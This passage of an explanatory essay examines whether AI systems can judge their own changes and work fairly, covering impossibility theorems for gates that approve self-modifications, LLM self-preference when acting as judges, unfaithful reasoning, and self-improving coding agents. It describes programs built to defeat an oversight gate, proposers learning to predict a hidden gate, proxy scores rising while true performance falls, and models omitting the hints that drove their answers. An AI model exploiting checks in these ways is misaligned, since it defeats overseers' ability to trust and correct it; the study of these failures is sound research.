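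Exact self-trust would lead to a contradiction for a sentence such as "on day *m*, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor supposes that the later probability will be 50% or more, the sentence is false, so its probability on that supposition should be zero, but exact self-trust would require it to be at least 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust theorem avoids this because the inductor has only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. It can suppose only that the later probability is roughly 50% or more. The probability it gives such a sentence ends up so close to 50% that this limited access doesn't show whether it is above or below.

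The inductor's trust is better founded than that of Dawid's forecaster, who was certain of his calibration whatever his record. The inductor has to learn from a separate process that keeps producing proved theorems, and its later beliefs deserve more trust partly because they take more of these theorems into account. But Garrabrant and colleagues stress that the guarantees hold only in the long run, and that the bounds on how long this takes are poor. The algorithm is also too inefficient to use, and it doesn't make decisions. It could estimate the chance that a rewritten program will give a certain output, but something else would have to decide whether to install the program.

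### A candidate that is good only if rejected

A procedure that accepts or rejects proposed changes to an agent is called a gate. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, asked whether any automatic gate can be perfect. They write *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 if the gate approves replacing program *p* with program *q*, and *V*(*p*, *q*) = 0 if it rejects the change. The gate must always reach a verdict. *J* is the true score, which measures how good a program really is and which nobody need be able to compute. The gate is

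- sound if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 always implies *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), so that it never approves a change that isn't an improvement;
- complete if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) always implies *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, so that it never rejects a real improvement.

They prove that no gate is both, even for a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Let the old program *p* output 0, and so score 0. The new program *q* contains a copy of the gate. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q* itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects, so the verdict is wrong in either case.

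| Gate's verdict on *q* | Output of *q* | True score of *q* | Mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 0 | 0 | The gate approves a change that isn't an improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate rejects a real improvement |

Whichever verdict the gate reaches is wrong. *q* can run a check on its own code because a theorem proved by the logician Stephen Kleene in the 1930s guarantees that programs can obtain and use their own full description. The gate always reaches a verdict, so *q* always finishes the check and produces an output. Forecasters fail in much the same way in Oakes's example, where the weather depends on the forecast.

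The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, as long as some programs score higher than others. Such scores include success on a set of tasks and expected reward in an environment.

A designer might settle for a search procedure that looks through a list of proposals and returns one improvement if there are any, without having to judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues even let the procedure read the code of the program that generates the list. Suppose the generator proposes *q* first and then only copies of *p*, and *q* outputs 0 if the search returns *q* and 1 if it doesn't.

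- If the search returns *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and isn't an improvement.
- If it returns a copy of *p*, that isn't an improvement either.
- If it returns nothing, then *q* outputs 1, so the search has missed an improvement that was on the list.

The main theorem also implies that no gate can use coin tosses to give the right verdict on each pair of programs with a probability of at least two thirds. If one could, another program could run it on every possible sequence of tosses and adopt the majority verdict. With three tosses, for example, there are eight sequences, and the program would approve a change that the gate approves in six of them. The majority would always be right, so this program would be a perfect gate of the kind that the theorem rules out.

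Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write the candidate that defeats it, but the candidate still exists. A system that proposes changes could also learn to predict a hidden gate's verdicts from past ones or from leaked comments. Giving the gate a memory does not help, because for every state it can be in, some candidate defeats it in that state. Dividing the work between an AI system that proposes changes and another that reviews them does not help either, because a single program could simulate both.

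The theorems cover only computable procedures that always reach a verdict, so they do not apply to human reviewers. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But it is not evidence that a human could judge perfectly, and a program that could predict a reviewer's verdict could make that verdict wrong in the same way.

### How much of this is Rice's theorem

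In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Once *p* is fixed, "scores higher than *p*" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is therefore close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and that their proof methods are old.

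They claim to add three things to Rice's theorem. Their proof builds the candidate that defeats a gate, whereas Rice's theorem states only that no perfect gate exists. They also cover the search for a single improvement, which Rice's theorem doesn't address and which looks easier than judging every candidate. Finally, they work out which restrictions make a guarantee possible again.

Schmidhuber had already considered Rice's theorem as an objection to the Gödel machine. He replied that the theorem concerns properties of functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. His reply is fair for particular cases, since programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs even though no single method works for all of them. For example, it may be easy to prove that a subroutine now runs twice as fast.

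### What a time limit restores

Perfect judgement is possible if the gate measures something more limited than the true score. Moser and colleagues use a proxy score that counts a program as successful only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps. They also limit how many proposals the search considers and how long it waits for each. The search can then run each candidate for up to *T* steps and return the first that beats the old program. It always finishes, and any candidate it returns is better by the proxy score. It also finds an improvement by that score whenever the proposals within its limits include one.

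The candidate *q* can no longer make the search fail. To do the opposite of what the search predicts, *q* must first run the search, which takes more than *T* steps in total because it uses up to *T* steps on each candidate. So *q* runs out of time before it gets the result, and it scores 0.

The search can calculate a different limit for each program, as long as it fixes the limit before it starts testing. For an agent that interacts with an environment, Moser and colleagues require, in addition to a time limit, a finite number of actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, and probabilities and rewards that a computer can calculate exactly.

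### When the proxy rises and the true score falls

These guarantees cover one change at a time and apply only to the proxy score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the proxy score and lower the true one. Suppose there are six tasks. The true score is the number a program eventually gets right, but the gate counts only those it gets right within the time limit. Each new version solves one slow task quickly enough to count but no longer solves another slow task, so the proxy score rises by one and the true score falls by one.

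| Version | Right, within the limit | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate is right to approve all three changes by the proxy score, but the program ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. In general, with 2*k* tasks, the proxy score can rise from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. No program in the series predicts or deceives the gate, so preventing *q*'s trick doesn't prevent this kind of decline.

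Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit. With a limit long enough to count the slow successes, the original would score 6 and the latest version 3, making the loss obvious. But for any fixed limit, someone could construct a similar series with even slower successes. No one has yet determined how fast the scores can diverge when proposals adapt to the schedule of longer tests.

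The example shows that decline is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens. Whether the changes count as decline also depends on how the true score is defined. Here a right answer gets full credit however late it arrives, so the changes are for the worse. For someone who needed every answer within the time limit, the last version would be the best of the four.

### Cautious gates

A gate can still be useful with only one of the two guarantees, soundness or completeness. A gate that rejects every change is sound and one that approves every change is complete, but neither is much use. A more useful gate, like a Gödel machine, approves a change only when given a proof that it is an improvement. If the proof system is sound, this gate never approves a change for the worse, but it fails to approve infinitely many real improvements.

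With Moser and colleagues' simple score, the gate misses some improvements because it can't confirm that the old program scores 0. If the new program succeeds, anyone can prove it by running the program until it outputs 1. Running the old program also proves that it fails if it stops with the wrong output. But the old program may instead fail by running forever, and for some programs that do, no proof of this exists. If an agent starts from a version that is known to stop and fail, every improvement has a proof. With more demanding scores, such as one that requires a program never to crash on any input, the unprovable fact may be about the new program instead.

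A gate can also allow for measurement error. Suppose it can estimate any program's score only to within 0.01. If it approves a change only when the new version's estimate is more than 0.02 higher, it will never approve a change that lowers the score, though it will reject some small improvements.

### How far the proofs reach

The theorems about gates support step 4 of the claim about perfect objectivity, that no agent is perfectly objective, because they show that no program can judge every possible change without error. However, they are worst-case results. They establish that at least one of infinitely many possible candidates defeats a gate, but not how often the gate will be wrong in practice. A program could improve itself many times without ever meeting such a candidate, and Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement. The danger is greater when whatever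 proposes the changes can learn to predict the gate, since it may then find the gate's mistakes much more often than it would by chance.

The theorems also don't show that a program is a worse judge of itself than of others. The candidate *q* defeats any automatic gate it can run, because it can compute the gate's verdict in advance. This is true whether the gate is part of the old program or belongs to a rival company. Löb's theorem does concern self-reference, but a system that can't prove its own soundness may still be sound, and may judge its own successors exactly as it judges those of other systems.

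All of these results also assume a standard of value that is fixed before the judging begins, such as Schmidhuber's utility function or Moser and colleagues' true score. The two versions of the report-writing program could each have a gate that makes no errors by its own weights, yet one gate would replace the honest policy with the careless one and the other would not.

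## Do current AI systems judge their own work fairly?

The theorems about gates don't establish how often real AI systems misjudge their own work. Researchers have mostly studied this in language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write answers, reports and computer code. Developers also use these models to mark answers, because people are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of them. A model's verdicts may decide which system ranks first in a comparison, or which answers earn a reward when a developer trains the next model. Sometimes the same model writes the answers and marks them.

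### How a model acts as a judge

The developer gives the judge a question, one or more answers and some instructions. The judge may choose the better of two answers, score an answer, or say whether it meets each criterion on a list, called a rubric. The judge usually isn't told who wrote the answers.

AI judges have faults unrelated to who wrote an answer. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4 reversed its preference between two news summaries 25% of the time when the researchers swapped their order, and the weaker Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. Researchers therefore usually ask for each verdict twice, once in each order. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts contradictory verdicts as a tie.

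Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own output, meaning any text written by the same underlying model, above equally good output from elsewhere. Panickssery and colleagues found signs of self-preference when GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then compared the summaries. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 agrees, it should give its own summary 30%. But each pair's figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one judge in each pair favoured itself.

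GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, both could do so more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove it.

### When the model's own answer is wrong

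A model that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting a separate "gold" judgement of each answer from the judge's score, but the result is only as accurate as that judgement. Questions with checkable answers are a more reliable test.

Chen and colleagues looked at maths, general knowledge and programming problems where exactly one of two answers was right. On maths, when the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

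These figures are compatible because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is the right one in 960 of 1,000 cases, and it prefers its own answer in 950 of those. In the other 40 cases its answer is wrong, but it still prefers it 34 times. The model is then right in 950 of the 984 cases (97%) where it prefers its own answer, yet it catches only 6 of the 40 mistakes it would need to find in order to improve.

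Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a more extreme case with OpenAI's GPT-5. The model had to predict whether programs would pass particular tests, and the researchers checked its predictions by running the programs. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass if it had written the program itself as if an unrelated model had. For example, if it wrongly predicted a pass for 1% of the unrelated models' failures, it would do so for 20% of its own.

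The criteria in this experiment were entirely objective, so its results show that a precise standard doesn't guarantee an impartial judge. But GPT-5 was the most extreme of the twelve judges. The ratio was below 2 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two judges showed no sign of favouring themselves.

### Bias or inability

A model that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution. If Ines gets question 12 wrong, she may prefer any wrong answer that seems sensible to her, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating four earlier studies with a control. They took questions that the judging model had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement.

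The table gives some of their results on general knowledge questions. I have worked out the middle column from the other two.

| Judge | Chance of voting for its own wrong answer | Chance of voting for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points |
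| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |

Subtracting this baseline left only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Most of the remaining bias was in the larger models. The experiments used mainly older models, so they don't show how much of GPT-5's bias would remain under the same control. Pombal and colleagues did check whether GPT-5's failures were just harder to spot, by grouping the programs by how hard the twelve judges found them. GPT-5's ratio fell but was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and it was zero in the easiest group.

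### The same answer before eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models by keeping each answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

*D* = (average place from the other seven judges) − (place from the model that wrote it).

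First place counts as 1, so a positive *D* means the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The average *D* was +1.22 places. The average places in the table are calculated from the paper's win rates and *D* values.

| Model | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other seven | *D* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
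| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

Doctors haven't finished checking the answers, so nobody yet knows their true order. Even so, the eight judges can't all be right about themselves. In any ranking of eight answers, the places add up to 36. The places that the models gave their own answers add up to only about 27.5 before rounding, so on average each model put itself about 1.07 places too high, whatever the true order is. (*D* is slightly larger because each judge also pushes other answers down to make room for its own.)

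Comparing the models with one another is harder. Claude Opus 5 looks much less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other judges already ranked Opus's answers second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. Scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra marked strictly and gave even its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but it was less strict with them than with other models' answers and ranked them above 94% of their rivals.

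The judges' bias doesn't seem to come mainly from recognizing their own answers. When Ansari and colleagues told them who had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. The judges may be responding to a familiar style, or to a standard for good answers that also shaped what they wrote. If so, they are applying a consistent standard that happens to suit their own work, like the two report-writing programs that each gave themselves 7.5.

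Other experiments have found models that are biased against their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired answers of almost equal quality, showed each pair to a judge in both orders, and recorded how often the judge chose its own answer both times. The baseline was how often the judge chose a given answer both times when other models had written the pair. Of 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no significant bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%, so it wasn't impartial either.

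It isn't clear why Yang and colleagues found so many self-critical models when Ansari and colleagues found none. The two groups tested different models on different questions. Yang and colleagues also used GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which answers were equally good, so any preferences those two models shared would have affected the results. I think self-preference is common in language models but not universal, and a measurement on one task is weak evidence of how the same model will behave on another.

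### Shared mistakes

A judge can also favour models that think as it does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this by comparing the models' mistakes. Two accurate models will agree often even if they have nothing in common, so the measure has to allow for chance. A simple version is

*k* = (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*),

where *c* is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time, *e* = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91% of questions, *k* = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this to take account of which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

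The researchers then asked nine models to mark other models' answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. These judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a weaker relation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

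This affects how we should read the control that Roytburg and colleagues used. A judge that accepts any answer containing its own kind of mistake will vote for another model's wrong answer for the same reason that it votes for its own. Subtracting one set of votes from the other is right for testing whether the judge is impartial. But a program deciding whether to install a new version of itself also needs an accurate verdict, and a mistake it shares with the new version can mislead it even if it has no favouritism.

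### Looking again

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether models could find and fix their own mistakes by reviewing their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second.

Some earlier studies reported that self-correction worked, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a review would fix 5 of its mistakes but spoil 8 of its right answers. Its score would fall to 77. If an answer key prevented it from changing the right answers, its score would rise to 85, although the model would be no better at telling which answers need changing.

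Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether AI models correct their own mistakes as reliably as they correct a user's. Tsui put the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, the 14 models tested failed to correct about 64% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models were often able to correct these errors but didn't do so without a prompt.

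Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of working before they answer, and they often stop to correct a step. Developers produce this behaviour partly by training models on problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct answers. Such a model can correct itself without outside feedback while answering, but it learned to do so from a great deal of outside feedback. Its success on checkable problems doesn't show that it can correct itself equally well on questions whose answers nobody can check.

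It is also unclear whether more reasoning makes a model a fairer judge. Chen and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the tendency to defend wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results with their stricter control, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on an instruction-following test.

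### Reports from the inside

A model that could observe its own internal processes might notice errors that it can't find by rereading its answer. Agolli's argument about internal signals depends on a possibility like this. But a model can also plausibly describe a process that never took place. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

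A reasoning model's written reasoning can be incomplete too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where a model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the real reason for the answer.

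Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the best evidence that models have some access to their own states. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. At the settings that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it hardly ever reported one when Lindsey hadn't added anything.

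Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice blindness studies. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model tended to say that it was an accident. If he also planted the idea of bread in its earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to say it had meant to write the word and give a reason. Its answer therefore depended on something besides the text of its reply, whereas the participants holding the wrong photograph seem to have relied on the photograph alone. But Lindsey could still get a false answer from the model by changing that internal activity.

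The most capable models did best in Lindsey's experiments, so newer ones may do better still. But detecting a planted concept one time in five is far from knowing whether one's reasoning was sound.

### From proof to test scores

Some AI systems already rewrite their own code based on their judgments of themselves. An early example was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to modify its own rules of thumb. It depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rely on a proof instead of a user's judgment, but useful proofs about complicated programs are very hard to find.

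Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with test scores in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, and it can edit its own code. It keeps an archive of versions and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That version examines some of its failures and proposes a change to its own code.
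3. The changed version attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than the version it came from.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On a second set, covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and working methods. Keeping weaker versions helped because some of them led to better ones later.

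A higher test score is real improvement by a standard outside the system, since a program either passes the tests or doesn't. But selecting a system by its test scores makes it better at whatever raises those scores, which may differ from what its designers want.

A test score can also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied programs that check whether a user has permission to act. Such a program can run faster by remembering the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changes. The faster version passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw permission without changing the token, so the faster version kept allowing actions it should have blocked.

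Researchers ran 48 histories of self-improvement, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing which versions to keep and revise. In 22 of them, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old score, although the archive always contained a correct one. When the researchers retested the archived programs under the new rule, the system chose a correct program in all 48 histories. On separate tests that the system had never used, three of those programs were still unsafe.

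The researchers designed the new rule to break the shortcut, so the figure of 22 doesn't estimate how often this would happen in practice. The old scores were accurate when the system recorded them, but became outdated because the world changed while the program stayed the same. In the proof by Moser and colleagues, by contrast, the program gets worse as its score rises.

Detecting the fault didn't always fix it. Some systems keep the present version whenever they reject all proposed replacements, even if the present version has failed the same tests. Zhang and colleagues found 14 such cases in a comparison that started from failed programs. Keeping the present version left all 14 unsafe, while restoring the original program made all 14 safe. The system had judged every candidate correctly but had no instructions for what to do when none was good enough.

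### How much of AI research does AI do?

AI companies want to know how much their models are speeding up the development of the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of AI's part in the company's own research. By this measure, its Claude models "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

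We can't assume that the ratings are too high, since some Claude models in the experiments above rated their own work harshly. A fixed error of a few points would matter little to so large a rise, just as a person who always overrates herself by 10 points can still measure her progress. If the ratings were twice as high as they should be, the true share would still have reached 13%. An error that grew over time would be more worrying, for example if newer models produced work that looked increasingly convincing to the model that rates it.

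Even if AI leads a quarter of the work, research may not go much faster. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Suppose a project needs 100 days of human work and AI takes over 26 of them completely. The other 74 days of work remain, so the project goes at most 1.35 times as fast. The two findings are therefore consistent, though both come from a company assessing itself.

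In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues had outside researchers judge AI agents' work. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but these researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

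Two cases are too few to show how often AI research would fail, and the judges had a stake of their own because they were comparing the agents' work with their own research. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent can complete every task in a project yet produce a paper that experts wouldn't accept, so an index based on the share of tasks it leads may overstate its contribution to knowledge.

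### When training produces the approval

Developers also shape the values by which a model judges itself. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. The company hopes Claude will examine these values and come to endorse them as its own, which it describes as a kind of reflective equilibrium. But it says it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the company got things right, because training on the document shaped that endorsement. It also says it wants to know where Claude disagrees.

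A model's endorsement of the constitution it was trained on seems to be weak evidence that the constitution is sound, while an objection seems to be stronger evidence that it is flawed. Suppose a model trained on a sound constitution would endorse it 98% of the time, and a model trained on a flawed one would endorse it 90% of the time. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that the constitution is sound by 98/90, or about 1.09. An objection divides those odds by 5, because it is five times as likely if the constitution is flawed (10% against 2%).

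The numbers are invented. A model might also object to a sound constitution because its training went wrong in some other way, so an objection is a reason to re-examine both the document and the model. Human upbringing raises a similar problem, since people tend to approve of the values they grew up with. But a child usually meets people with other values, while a developer can train a model directly to approve of a particular document.

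## Does avoiding human-type conflict require objectivity?

If a developer trains a model to approve of its own values, the model may have no conflict over them, even if they are bad. This counts against the claim that only a perfectly objective agent could improve itself without human-type conflict. The claim assumes that a judgment that isn't objective leaves room for dispute. But even then a dispute need not arise, because two agents can share the same one-sided view.

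Suppose two copies of a program plan routes for the same delivery van. Both are designed to get the parcels delivered quickly, and both use an old map showing a bridge that has since closed. They choose the same route over the bridge, and when the van has to turn round, they change it in the same way. The copies never disagree, even though both were wrong about the bridge.

These copies have the same goal and information. Agents that start with different information can also come to agree without being accurate.

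### When people cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

In one of Aumann's examples, two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. Say Ines gets heads and Omar gets tails. They both use the rule that Dawid's forecaster used for rain, (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so Ines puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and Omar puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know of one head and one tail, so they change their figures to 1/2.

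Agreement can take longer if neither knows how much evidence the other has. Suppose Ines and Omar each make four tosses, and she gets three heads while he gets one. Their figures are again 2/3 and 1/3, but Ines can't tell whether Omar's figure comes from four tosses or only one. She should move to 1/2 if he made four, but only to 4/7 if he made one. Her new figure will depend on how likely she thinks each possibility is, and it will give Omar a clue about her tosses. Aumann's result implies that they will keep exchanging figures until the figures are equal.

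Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely possibilities, which we can treat as cards numbered 1 to 4. Cards 1 and 4 are red, and the others are black. Someone draws a card, tells Ines whether it is from the lower pair (1 and 2) or the upper pair (3 and 4), and tells Omar only whether it is card 4.

| Card drawn | Colour | Ines's probability of red | Omar's probability of red |
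| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Red | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Black | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Red | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the card is 1. Ines knows that it is 1 or 2, so she can work out that Omar's figure is 1/3. Omar knows that Ines's figure is 1/2, because it always is. They know each other's figures and still disagree. But the figures aren't common knowledge, because Omar thinks the card might be 3, in which case Ines wouldn't know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1.

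If Omar announces his figure, Ines learns nothing new, but they both now know that she can rule out card 4. She then announces that her figure is still 1/2. If the card had been 3, she would have known that it was black and announced 0. Omar can therefore rule out card 3, and he changes his figure to 1/2 as well.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge, which is now cards 1 and 2. Since Ines's probability is common knowledge, it must be the same whatever she might have learned within that set, so it must equal the probability of red given the whole set. Omar's probability must equal this too, for the same reason, so his and Ines's probabilities are the same.

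Agreement didn't necessarily make Omar more accurate. If the card had been 2, the same conversation would have moved him from 1/3 to 1/2, although the card was black. The theorem requires Ines and Omar to have the same prior and to trust what they tell each other, but that prior can be wrong. If a cheating dealer always dealt card 2, they would still settle on 1/2.

People who respect each other often disagree, as Aumann acknowledged. He thought this might be evidence that they have different priors, but they might also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. The bias blind spot would make such suspicions common. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, use the literature on agreement to ask whether people who knowingly disagree are honestly seeking the truth.

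### Disagreement about where priors come from

Aumann's theorem doesn't cover people with different priors, but Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that such differences are harder to justify than they seem. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and who attribute this to their different priors. Hanson asks what each believes about how she came to have her prior.

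Suppose a gene affects people's priors. People with one variant start out 70% confident that the universe is infinite, and people with the other start out 30% confident. An astronomer who accepts ordinary genetics thinks the size of the universe didn't influence which variant she inherited. So if she imagines not yet knowing which variant she has, learning it shouldn't change her opinion about the universe.

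Hanson's condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is

*q*ᵢ(*E* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*).

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the priors the agents receive, *E* is any event, and *q*ᵢ is agent *i*'s "pre-prior", which describes what she would have believed before she knew anyone's prior. In other words, her prior should be what she would have believed after learning which priors everyone had received. The astronomer's pre-prior gives the same probability of an infinite universe whichever gene variant she has. That probability can't be both 70% and 30%, so she can't let the gene decide her prior.

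She could keep her 70% prior if she believed she would have received it only where an infinite universe really was that likely. She would also have to believe that the other astronomer's prior was evidence about the universe only through its correlation with her own. Ordinary genetics supports neither belief, because the same rules of inheritance apply to both astronomers. Hanson makes a similar point about children who absorb their outlook from the adults around them. So if two people satisfy his condition and still have different priors, they must also disagree about where those priors came from.

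*Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a forum post, applies Hanson's argument to an AI system designed by a drunk programmer. The system's prior includes an "optimism" setting, where −100 makes it expect disaster everywhere and +100 makes it expect heaven. If the system learned how it got its setting, the argument would require it to agree with the versions of itself that might have had other settings.

Another post, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, calls the argument "not clearly right" but says that if it is right, it gives a strong reason to accept common priors. One difficulty is that Hanson allows agents to start from different pre-priors. Two AI systems from rival companies might each think that its own developers chose its prior well and that the other's were careless. Both could satisfy his condition and still disagree. If they agreed about their origins, they would share a prior,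 but it might still be wrong.

The argument is also about probabilities. One version of the report-writing program gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3, but these weights aren't probabilities, so pre-rationality gives the versions no reason to make them equal.

### The same facts and different aims

Two astronomers who agree about all the facts and are impartial may still conflict over who gets to use the only telescope tonight. Ada wants to observe a comet and Ben wants to observe an exploding star, and both know exactly what each observation would reveal. They are impartial because Ada would want someone to observe the comet even if it were Ben's project, and Ben feels the same about the star.

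A defender of the claim could reply that Ada and Ben aren't yet perfectly objective. If there is a fact about which observation matters more, a perfectly objective judge would know it. Two such judges would agree about who should have the telescope, and if they cared about this fact more than anything else, they would have nothing to fight over. But this reply works only if there is such a fact and the judges act on it. They might not act on it, because according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, even a very intelligent judge might not care about such a fact. Even if both conditions held, the two observations might matter equally, and then Ada and Ben would need an arbitrary rule such as tossing a coin.

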